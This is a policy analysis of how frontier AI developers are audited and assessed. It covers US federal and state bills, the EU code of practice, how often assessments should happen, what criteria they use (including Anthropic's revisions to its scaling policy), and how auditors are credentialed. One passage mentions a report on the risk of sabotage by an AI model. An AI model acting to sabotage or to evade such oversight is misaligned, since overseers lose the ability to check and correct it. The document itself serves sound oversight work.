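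| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
| AI spending over 36 months | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Assessor | A competent third party | The same, plus a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department |
| Question | Has the company followed its framework? | The same, plus whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate |
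| Interval | Yearly | The same, plus a verifier's report at least every six months and further reports after certain changes |

The bill defines adequacy by weighing a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, considering the likelihood and size of each. Judging this is much harder for the verifier than checking a company's promises. The verifier would have access to personnel, systems and documents, and would have to describe any material limit on that access in its report. The government and the company would receive each report at the same time.

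Because the bill counts spending as well as revenue, it would cover some companies that Illinois does not. A company that had spent $3 billion on AI and earned $60 million over three years would need a federal audit but not an Illinois one. If it had earned only $40 million, it would need neither.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The bill, H.R. 9925, had five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It grew out of a discussion draft that Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) described in June. Under that draft, a licensed auditor would have assessed every developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue every six months, whereas the bill reserves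 licensed verifiers for the largest companies.

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee in mid-September and that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. The office of Lori Trahan, his Democratic partner on the package, said the package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. If Congress passed it in that form before 2028, the Illinois audit might never take place. However, this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* on 1 December that Democrats had won majorities in both chambers and that their AI policy was still unclear.

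Even if the bill passed quickly, the first assessment report might not come until about two years after enactment. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and a very large developer would have a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire a verifier. If the department took the full 180 days and issued that licence the day it finished the rules, the developer could wait until about eighteen months after enactment to hire a verifier, and the first report could come six months later.

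### Mandates that stop short of an audit

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Well-run listed companies have similar layers of oversight. But the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a signatory that dropped its auditor would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

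Signing the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies use the code to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches those duties up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Signatories agree that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will test models that pose systemic risk. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is similar in safety to one already assessed, or if they searched early, including through a public call, and found no suitable evaluator.

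That is an outside test of a model, which is narrower than an audit of the company. Signatories review their own safety frameworks at least once a year. For their most capable models, they update the risk reports they send to the EU's AI Office at least every six months, with some exceptions. The code therefore involves outsiders more directly in testing the model than the Illinois act does, but it leaves it mostly to the company and the regulator to check whether the company kept its promises.

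California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2026) sees the state laws as an emerging national standard for transparency, but neither requires an audit. Under SB 53, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties and disclose how far they were involved, so a developer that hardly used them could comply by saying so. Supporters had pushed for audits in both states, according to MultiState. SB 1047, the earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits.

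### How long a yearly conclusion lasts

An assessor's conclusion starts to age on the day the fieldwork ends. How fast depends on how often the thing assessed changes. Suppose changes that matter come at random, once every *k* days on average. The chance that none has happened *t* days after the assessment is e^(−t/k). If assessments are *T* days apart, the average share of the time for which the latest conclusion still describes the current state is:

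(k/T) × (1 − e^(−T/k))

Gomez and colleagues' figure of one major model release about every 110 days gives one value for *k*. For comparison, we assume that safeguard settings change every 30 days and that the company reorganises its safety governance every two years.

| Time between assessments | Safeguards (30 days) | Models (110 days) | Governance (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3% | 10% | 52% |
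| 1 year | 8% | 29% | 79% |
| 6 months | 16% | 49% | 88% |
| 3 months | 31% | 68% | 94% |
| 1 week | 89% | 97% | over 99% |

So anyone who looked up the latest yearly conclusion about a developer's models on a given day would find it out of date about 70 per cent of the time if releases came at random, and 85 per cent of the time if they came exactly every 110 days. Even with random releases, the conclusion would already be out of date in almost half of cases when it was published if the auditor took six weeks to write the report, as the assessors in Edmonton did, and the developer then used its full 30 days under the Illinois act.

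These figures are based on the assumption that every change invalidates the conclusion, which is too pessimistic. A minor release may leave the risk unchanged. A finding that the company tested every model before release in 2028 also stays true, because it covers a past period. Readers still have to judge how far it applies to 2029, and it may be a good guide if the same people still run the same procedure.

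This is also why an oil platform can go three years between audits. Equipment and contractors change all the time, but the offshore rules require the operator to review every change in equipment, other than like-for-like replacements, and every change in procedures, staff or operating conditions before making it. New and significantly modified facilities need a further review before start-up. The auditors check that these reviews happen. If they do, the audit's conclusion can still hold after the pumps and valves the auditors saw have been replaced.

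With equally strict change control, an AI developer could keep the findings of a yearly audit valid for longer. Before a model was released or a filter loosened, someone would have to check the change against the safety framework and record the decision. Deciding which changes count is difficult. Under the Illinois act, the developer explains in its own framework how it decides that a model is substantially modified. The federal bill would leave the criteria to the Commerce Department, which is better because a developer in a hurry has an incentive to call a change small.

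### Assessments triggered by events

A mandate can also tie assessment to a company's activities. In the American Arctic, federal rules in the eCFR require an audit every year that a company drills exploratory wells. The auditors must visit every facility while drilling is under way, and must start and finish each facility's audit within 30 days of the start of its well. BSEE may shut down all or part of the operation if it isn't satisfied with the company's corrections. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be an audit during the training and release of each major model, when managers are making important decisions and can still change them.

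BSEE may also order an extra audit at the operator's expense after an event, or when its inspections raise concerns. The EPA's third-party clause works similarly. Such triggers focus audits on companies that have given cause for concern, but an accident is a poor first signal of a risk defined by more than 50 deaths. A useful trigger for AI would have to come earlier, such as when a model crosses a capability threshold, when the company removes a safeguard, or when staff begin to use a much more capable model internally.

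The FRONTIER Act has triggers of this sort. A verifier would have to send a supplemental report within seven days of concluding that new information, unexpected abilities or material changes to a model had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. Because the seven days run from the verifier's conclusion, if a developer switched off a filter and the verifier heard of it a month later, the report could arrive 37 days after the change. The Commerce Department could also order an assessment at any time, to check a result or to follow up a serious incident.

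Event triggers also miss gradual decline, because nobody files a notice when a safety team loses its best people one by one or when reviews shrink from a week to an afternoon. An auditor who comes every year and compares the files with last year's has some chance of noticing, so triggered reviews work better as a supplement to fixed-interval audits than as a replacement.

### Resident examiners

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, assigns resident teams to the largest ones to work with them all year. Federal law also requires a full on-site examination of large banks at least every twelve months. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission likewise stations inspectors at American nuclear power plants. Resident inspectors can attend the meeting at which managers decide to postpone a repair, rather than having to reconstruct the discussion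 from the minutes later.

In the table above, weekly checks keep conclusions about safeguards current 89 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for yearly checks. The weekly figure is the best case for resident assessors, because it assumes that they notice every change and judge it correctly. Resident assessors are also expensive, and they can come to see problems the way their hosts do.

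Examiners may also see a problem but not make sure it is resolved. Wells Fargo employees opened large numbers of accounts that customers had not requested, which became a widely known scandal in 2016. The OCC's own review, published the following year, found that its examiners had known as early as January 2010 of some 700 whistleblower complaints about the bank's sales practices. They raised the matter with a senior manager, but the review found no record that they had made the bank resolve it.

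Cost is less of an obstacle in AI than in most industries because there are so few companies. Scott Franklin, the Florida Republican who introduced the FRONTIER Act with Obernolte, said it focuses on a "handful" of developers, Ripon Advance reported. A team of five at each of six companies would take thirty people, although few people have the skills and the developers would like to hire most of them. The bill doesn't require verifiers to work in a developer's offices, though they could choose to, and its "ongoing assessment" with access to staff and systems comes close to that.

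A sensible schedule would assess each part of the safety programme at its own interval. The yearly interval that Gomez and colleagues suggest for internal audits would also suit external assessments of governance. Each major model needs one review before wide internal use and another before release. Safeguards that engineers can change within hours need continuous monitoring, either by an embedded assessor or through automatic records that an assessor can read.

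Continuous assessment also needs someone who can act on a warning immediately. Under the bill, a verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's development or use. Illinois does not designate anyone for its auditors to alert, and its attorney general can seek a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation.

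## Choosing the criteria to assess against

Whoever chooses the criteria for an audit largely decides what passing it can mean. Two auditors with the same access to the same AI developer could reach opposite verdicts if one checks whether the company follows its own safety framework and the other asks whether that framework would prevent a disaster. The audit that Illinois will require is mainly of the first kind.

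### Four kinds of criteria

Criteria differ in who decides what counts as safe enough. A regulator decides in advance when it writes a prescriptive rule, such as one requiring technicians to test every relief valve once a year. A management-system standard lets the company choose how often to test but requires it to have a method for choosing. A regulator can also set a goal and require a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the plant is safe enough. An assessor can also hold the company to its own procedures.

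| Criteria | Who decides what is safe enough | What an assessor can conclude | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive rule | The regulator, in advance | The company did a specified thing | Whether the rule suits this plant |
| Management-system standard | The company, by a method that meets the standard | The company has the required processes and uses them | Whether the processes lead to good decisions |
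| Goal with a safety case | The company proposes, the regulator accepts or refuses | The argument and its evidence hold up | Hazards that neither side thought of |
| The company's own procedures | The company | The company keeps its word | Whether the promise was good enough |

Prescriptive rules are easy to check and treat every company alike, but they are best suited to hazards that people already understand. For example, a rule requiring yearly valve tests does little to protect a plant whose valves clog within four months.

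Britain adopted safety cases for offshore platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Operators must show that they have identified the hazards that could cause a major accident and reduced the risks as far as reasonably practicable. An assessor who knows enough engineering to challenge the argument can therefore say something about the danger itself. The method fails when people write the case to confirm what they already believe. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe.

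### Why management-system standards test for process

ISO 45001, the international standard for managing health and safety at work, applies to any organisation. It requires a company to identify hazards, assess risks, consult workers, investigate incidents and audit itself, and it requires senior managers to review the results. It does not set a level of safety that the company must reach. RP 75, the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice for offshore operators, addresses hazards more directly, with elements on hazard analysis, changes to equipment and mechanical integrity. The US government wrote it into the offshore rule that followed the Deepwater Horizon accident. Even so, an auditor using RP 75 mostly checks whether the operator has a procedure for each element and follows it.

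A standard that covers very different plants can hardly specify a valve size or a test interval, so it can only require what all of them need, such as a person responsible for each hazard and a record of what that person did. A plant whose valves clog can therefore pass an ISO 45001 audit by showing the auditor a hazard register, a test schedule and a full set of signed records.

Defenders of process criteria argue that an outsider can realistically check how a company handles its own failures. An auditor who visits a refinery one week and a paper mill the next will not understand either plant better than its engineers do, but can see whether they notice their own mistakes. Suppose bench tests found that a third of a plant's valves were stuck, and nobody asked why. The auditor can record a serious finding without knowing any chemistry, because the standard requires the company to investigate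 and correct such failures. This argument holds only if the plant's own data reveal the problem. If technicians clean each valve before they test it, the records will show no stuck valves and the auditor will have nothing to follow up.

### Compliance reviews of safety frameworks

Frontier AI developers have mostly written their own criteria. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, report that twelve companies had published safety frameworks by May 2025. They propose that an outside reviewer check whether a company follows its framework, and leave whether the framework is good enough to a separate adequacy review. A company that commissions a compliance review has to settle six questions, and they suggest three levels of ambition for answering them.

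| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and a firm that tests AI models | A Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What may they see? | High-level documents, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Also process documents and interviews with staff | Also daily communications, test results and technical systems |
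| How do they judge compliance? | Against the framework as written | Against a short list of controls | Against a detailed list of controls |
| What do outsiders learn? | That a review took place | The overall result, with a summary report for selected parties | A summary report, with detailed results for selected parties |
| What waits if there is a gap? | Nothing | Certain actions, until a few key areas comply | Certain actions, until a broader set of key areas complies |
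| When? | No fixed schedule | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Even the comprehensive version leaves the company a good deal of control. The company chooses the key areas, and Homewood and colleagues suggest it could delay a release only over findings it agrees with.

An outside review of whether a company follows its safety framework is expected to have three benefits. Staff are likely to follow the framework more closely if they know that someone will check, and may tell a reviewer what they have not told their managers. The board learns whether the company is doing what the board approved. Outsiders also learn this, including rival developers, some of which define acceptable risk partly by what their competitors release. The evidence for better behaviour comes from audit research in other fields, so the size of the effect at an AI company is a guess.

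External review also involves fees, managers' time and a risk of leaks. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. That is about twelve a year across all such companies and all kinds of third party, which suggests the risk is manageable, although a stolen frontier model could do far more harm than most stolen data. A reviewer may also wrongly clear a company, which leaves everyone who relies on the result worse off than if there had been no review. Employees may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or because their pay depends on the release.

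The criteria depend most on how the reviewer judges compliance. If the reviewer grades the framework as written, readers can match each grade to a promise, but the grade for a vague promise will also be vague. The reviewer can instead break each promise into controls. Homewood and colleagues give a mock example for the objective that a safety case should stay accurate after a model's release. They list five controls, each answered yes or no: two people monitor the safety case, the engineer on call has an escalation protocol, product managers have a system for sorting user feedback, someone reviews the threat model every quarter, and the team meets after each release. These controls make the promise checkable, but they assess process rather than accuracy, as ISO 45001 does, so a company could truthfully answer yes to all five while its safety case was wrong.

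Homewood and colleagues also describe a five-level maturity scale, on which a reviewer rates each process from "reactive" to "optimized". The usual target is the third level, at which a process is fully defined and staff carry it out consistently. To reach it, a company that forecasts when its models will reach dangerous capabilities would need to do so consistently and use the forecasts in its decisions. Managers learn more from this scale about what to improve, but it takes more resources to set up, and Homewood and colleagues think it probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

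### When the company moves the yardstick

A company that writes its own criteria can pass by lowering them. The changes to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) logs publicly, show how this can happen. In October 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month limit. The new version of the policy extended the limit to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. The explanation is plausible and three days hardly matter, but the next reviewer would have checked the company against a much looser limit. In May 2025 the company changed its security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first activated that standard for a model.

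The largest change came on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped that language. It separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some former commitments, such as security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model, are now recommendations.

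Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and that a footnote to the old pause commitment already allowed an exception if competitors pressed ahead. They also describe a change to the threshold for models that do AI research. Under the old policy, once a model could replace an entry-level researcher, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks. The new policy keeps only a much higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

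Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its newest model did not cross the entry-level threshold, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. A reviewer working from the old text could have asked for the reasoning because an obligation depended on it, which is no longer the case under the new text. The timing doesn't prove that the company changed its policy to avoid crossing the threshold. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and the new policy requires a broader risk report every three to six months. But a compliance review could not have shown whether the revision was sensible or merely convenient, because the company conforms to the text in force either way.

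Anthropic gives reasons for the rewrite that an auditor should take seriously. It argues that the world might become less safe if it stopped while less careful rivals continued. According to Williams and Freund, it also argues that the old thresholds gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached them, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Strict criteria may therefore lead a company that assesses itself to report dishonestly. An external assessor could reduce that problem, but the yearly third-party review in Anthropic's policy covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer would check that the risk reports came out on time, but not whether the risks were as low as the reports claimed.

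A company can also have more than one document to be assessed against. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to meet its legal duties. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists criticisms by the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who calls this framework weaker than the main policy and complains that it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. Anyone who reads that the company passed an audit therefore needs to know which document and version the auditor used. At least six versions of the main policy alone were in force at different times in 2026.

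### What a kept promise is worth

Still, it is useful to know whether a company keeps its public promises, because it may break its own rules without meaning to and without its managers knowing. Anthropic's 2024 review found lapses besides the late evaluations, including tests that left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but it could make that judgment only because it had checked whether it was following its rules.

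Publication also makes it embarrassing to lower the standard. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) describes changes to the policy since the previous report, including two revised thresholds. Critics could compare the policy's February text with its predecessor line by line, and some of them lost trust in the company. Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to think that an honest, weaker promise is better than a strong one the company would not keep. That seems right, as long as someone checks the weaker promise and tells readers that it is weaker. An assessor could do both by judging each decision against the version in force when it was made, and by listing every change in the criteria since the last audit with its likely effect on risk.

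Someone must also review adequacy to find out whether the promise is good enough. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company with regulation and industry best practice as well as its own policies, and to be free to set their own criteria and measures. The FRONTIER Act would require the verifiers of the largest developers to give an opinion on adequacy. Anthropic wrote in its February policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers' safety arguments are adequate.

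Under Anthropic's own policy, an external reviewer of a risk report comments on the strength of its reasoning and says where they disagree with its claims. This review is compulsory only if the report covers a model above the research threshold and omits so much that outsiders could not judge the conclusions. People within Anthropic's governance decide whether both conditions apply. A later change, also in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, request a review at other times. In practice, Anthropic has gone further than its policy requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had reviewed several risk reports over the past year and would publish its own risk assessments. According to thezvi, one METR review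 questioned a report's methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. A review that checked only compliance could not have reached either conclusion.

Adequacy reviews also have a weakness, because nobody has agreed how much catastrophic risk is acceptable. Anthropic's February policy replaced lists of required controls for future models, which Anthropic called "overly rigid", with a recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety. Such an argument is close to a safety case, but no regulator accepts or refuses it. Two competent reviewers could disagree about whether an argument is strong, and the company could prefer the more generous reviewer. The audit report therefore needs separate conclusions on conformance and adequacy, so that readers don't trust a much less certain judgement about risk as much as a firm verdict on whether the company kept its promises.

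### What ISO/IEC 42001 covers and omits

A published standard would at least be outside the company's control. The obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems. Independent bodies already certify companies against it, and ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for those bodies. A certified company must have an AI policy, clear responsibilities, a method for assessing risks, a procedure for assessing effects on people and society, and internal audits. An annex lists 38 controls on subjects such as data, documentation and suppliers, and the company must justify leaving any out.

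The standard does not list dangerous capabilities to test for, set a threshold at which a developer must act or specify how strong safeguards must be. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it is still assessed against criteria it wrote itself, even though someone else wrote the standard. The developer also defines the scope of its management system, so a certificate may cover the products it sells but leave out a more capable model that only its staff use.

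Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate is some evidence of orderly management, but a firm that uses someone else's model to sort job applications can earn the same one. Homewood and colleagues observe that the specialist firms that audit against the standard typically have more expertise in such uses of AI than in the underlying models.

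### Who is drafting shared standards

In June, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced the Appia Foundation, which aims to turn international standards into criteria that assessors can apply. OpenAI helped found it and expects third parties to use the criteria to check conformity, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. More precise wording would help auditors, but it would not add a limit on catastrophic risk if the underlying standards set none.

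OpenAI is also working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body of their own, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported in September. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokers, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. A federal agency supervises FINRA and approves most of its rules, whereas the three companies intend to proceed without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Joint criteria would be harder for one company to weaken alone, though the three could still agree on an undemanding standard.

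Governments are involved more loosely. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute offers to work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, and says it does not want to impose requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have also signed the "Paris call", whose signatories promise to develop and follow common technical standards. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared in November. In California, a group of experts was due to advise the governor that month on whether to set standards for an adequate AI audit, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

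The White House accord may produce criteria sooner. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes the outside auditors' task under the accord as assessing whether the companies' internal controls and detection systems work. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed at a meeting with administration officials to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore be in place a month before there is a settled standard to audit against.

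### Turning a vague clause into requirements

Until shared standards exist, assessors will have to work with clauses like one in the July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy. Under that clause, when an employee reports a possible breach, the company will "promptly investigate, take appropriate and proportional corrective action" if the report is substantiated, and document the report and its findings. Almost any response short of ignoring the report could fit those words. Before the audit, an assessor and the company could agree on more exact requirements, such as the illustrative time limits below.

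| Part of the clause | Checkable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate promptly | Within 3 working days, the company appoints an investigator who does not work for anyone named in the report; the investigator finishes within 30 days | Time-stamped entries that the assessor takes directly from the reporting system; the organisation chart |
| Correct appropriately | Within 10 working days of a substantiated finding, an executive outside the team concerned approves a correction, graded on a scale fixed in advance; someone then tests that it worked | Signed approvals; software change records; a repeat test of the safeguard |
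| Document | Every report and its outcome appears in the next quarterly update to the board | The board's papers, compared with the reporting system |

Suppose the assessor finds twelve reports in the system for the year. Each had a suitable investigator within three days, but one investigation took 74 days. Four reports were substantiated, and all four have an approved correction. One correction was to switch a filter back on, but when the assessor repeats the test, the filter is still off in a second product. The board's papers list eleven reports, leaving out the one that took 74 days to investigate. The company has failed all three requirements in ways a board would want to know about, yet under the original wording it could have called its response prompt and proportional.

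The assessment still requires some judgement. Only someone who understands the safeguards can tell whether a correction was graded properly, and a count of twelve reports doesn't show whether other employees were afraid to report.

Promises about technical strength are harder to turn into criteria. In the February version of the policy, Anthropic promises to keep filters "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its first set of filters against dangerous requests. To check this, an assessor would have to run the same attacks against the old and new filters, so Anthropic would have to keep the old ones working. Because attackers also improve, the new filters could beat the old ones on every attack and still let through more dangerous requests than the old ones did in their first year.

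## Finding and licensing competent assessors

Few auditors know how to attack an AI developer's filters, and most people who do have never planned an audit, sampled records or told a board that the evidence doesn't support its claims. Older industries also need people who understand both auditing and a dangerous technology, and they have several ways of finding, testing and supervising them.

### How auditors prove their competence

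ISO's guidelines for auditing management systems (ISO 19011) define competence as the ability to use knowledge and skills to get the intended result, so a course certificate alone doesn't prove it. Auditors need to know how to sample, interview, weigh evidence and write findings. They also need to know the sector, including, for a chemical plant, its hazards and the usual ways of controlling them. One person rarely has all of this, so ISO applies the requirement to the team as a whole. A team that lacks a skill can bring in a technical expert, who works under an auditor's direction.

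ISO recommends combining several methods to evaluate auditors: checking their education and work history, collecting feedback, interviewing them, testing them, watching them work and reviewing their finished audits. Suppose a certification company is considering someone for the plant with the 40 relief valves. Her records show a chemistry degree and twelve years of audits, all in paper mills. A written test can show whether she knows how a relief valve works. An experienced auditor has to watch her work to learn whether she would ask why every valve looks clean when it reaches the test bench.

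Companies that sell certificates must follow a stricter standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1, to be accredited. For each management-system standard and technical field they work in, they must set competence criteria for both auditors and the staff who choose the audit team and decide on the certificate. They must also observe auditors on site from time to time, which is called a witnessed audit. The people who decide on a certificate can't have carried out the audit.

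However, the certification company writes the detailed criteria for auditors itself, and it loses business when it has no qualified auditor to send. It can either train more auditors or define a technical field so broadly that experience with paper mills also qualifies an auditor for chemical plants.

### Assessors offshore, in airlines and at nuclear plants

The American offshore rule takes its auditor qualifications from the Center for Offshore Safety, which the American Petroleum Institute created after the Deepwater Horizon accident. The Center also accredits the firms that lead the audits. The government therefore gets criteria from people who know the platforms, but it relies on a body that the operators' trade association set up. The government's main protection is its power to decide which accreditors to approve.

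IATA, the airlines' association, qualifies auditors for particular disciplines, such as flight operations or aircraft maintenance. Candidates need working experience in the discipline and must complete IATA's training and carry out audits under supervision. A former maintenance engineer can't audit pilot training without qualifying for that as well. The same division would suit AI, because someone who can judge the quality of a pathogen test may know nothing about protecting a model from theft.

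The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) borrows most of its reviewers from other operators. They are qualified because they do the same jobs at their own plants as the people they review. A team might include a shift manager, a maintenance supervisor and a radiation protection specialist, along with some WANO staff. Reviewers receive brief training in the method and then spend a few weeks at the plant, mostly watching people work.

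Practitioners and professional auditors tend to notice different problems. A visiting shift manager who sees an operator silence an alarm without looking at the panel knows that the alarm probably goes off all day. A professional auditor may miss that, but is more likely to notice that someone filled in a month of inspection records with the same pen on the same afternoon. Practitioners may share their hosts' bad habits, tend to offer advice before they have established the facts, and may go easy on hosts who could be reviewing them next year. Professional auditors have seen more companies but can rely too much on checklists and written records.

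At an AI developer, a visiting engineer might notice that staff gave a model too few attempts or poor tools in a hacking test, so it scored lower than it should have. A professional auditor might notice that the test report is dated after the release decision. Either fault could make the company's conclusion worthless, and neither assessor is likely to find both.

### Who checks the assessors

An accreditation body checks the certification companies. In Britain this is UKAS, and in the United States the best-known is ANAB. Its assessors read files at the certification company's office and watch some of its auditors at work. Accreditation bodies also review one another. A team from other countries' accreditors visits, checks the accreditor against another standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and watches it assess a certification company. Accreditors that pass agree to recognise each other's accreditations.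 Two international associations ran this system until they merged into the Global Accreditation Cooperation at the start of 2026.

Accreditors assess one another, with no higher body above them. They rely on the same idea as the internal audit profession, which forbids two organisations to assess each other but allows three or more to do so in rotation.

Each level also checks only a small sample of the work below it. If a certification company carries out 2,000 audits a year and does 100 of them badly, an accreditor who watches ten at random has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no bad ones. The real chance is probably higher, because auditors take more care when someone is watching.

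### Inspecting finished audits

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) checks American financial auditors by examining their past work. Congress created it in 2002, after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had approved misleading accounts. The board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer.

Inspectors pick most files for signs of risk, such as a complicated business or a recent merger, and some at random. They read the working papers and question the team, concentrating on the difficult parts rather than repeating the audit. The most serious class of deficiency means the firm signed its opinion without enough appropriate evidence. Inspectors report other breaches of the rules separately. Criticisms of a firm's quality control stay confidential if the firm deals with them within a year.

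The board's staff reported serious deficiencies in 39 per cent of the audits inspected in 2024, down from 46 per cent in 2023. For the four largest American firms the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent.

A deficiency means that the auditor hadn't done enough work to know whether the company's accounts were right, so the accounts may still have been correct. The deficiency rate among inspected audits can also differ from the rate among all audits. Suppose a firm does 200 complicated audits, of which 40 per cent are deficient, and 800 simple ones, of which 10 per cent are, so that 16 per cent of all its audits are deficient. If inspectors choose 40 complicated files and ten simple ones, they should expect a rate of 34 per cent. A change in the rate from one year to the next may partly reflect a different choice of files.

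Even so, the figures suggest that a licence does not guarantee good work. These auditors pass demanding exams, apply detailed standards and know that inspectors may read their files. AI assessors have had far less time to agree on what counts as a good file.

In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees it, but the Senate left that proposal out of the final budget law. The board's chair resigned that July at the request of the SEC's chairman, and the SEC appointed a successor in January 2026.

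### Credentials for AI auditors

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, supplements ISO/IEC 17021-1 with requirements for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Their auditors need to understand AI technology, the life cycle of an AI system and how companies assess the system's effects on people. That is a reasonable baseline for auditing a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications. But ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't call for tests of dangerous capabilities, so a certification company could probably satisfy ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 42006 without employing anyone who can judge such tests.

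California has begun to regulate the auditors themselves through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. It is the first American state to do so, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). The texts of the laws appear in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) and GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

| | AB 1405: registry | SB 813: designation |
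|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered" audit | AI auditors who want to become "independent verification organisations" |
| Compulsory? | Yes, from 1 January 2029 | No |
| What applicants submit | The laws they audit under, any certifications, their procedure and the basis for claims about its reliability | Their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use |
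| Competence | The team must collectively have the knowledge and skills for the audit, including specialised expertise | The state must consider whether they employ or engage people with enough technical expertise |
| Loss of status | Removal after notice and a chance to correct or contest | Under procedures the state has yet to write, which must consider incompetence, false statements and lapses in cybersecurity |
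| State's deadline | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 |

A covered audit is one that examines the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to move faster, and they must now publish the criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The statutory date for the ban on unregistered auditing has not changed.

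The registry is closer to a directory than a licence, because the state doesn't examine applicants. A firm could register truthfully without having anyone who has ever tested a frontier model. It would break the law only when it sent an incompetent team to an audit, and officials would probably learn of that only if somebody complained. Licensed accountants face an even lighter check, because the law treats them as meeting its competence and independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards. If the state finds that an accountant has broken the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. The board is well placed to judge a conflict of interest, but less well placed to judge whether an accountant botched a test of a model's hacking ability.

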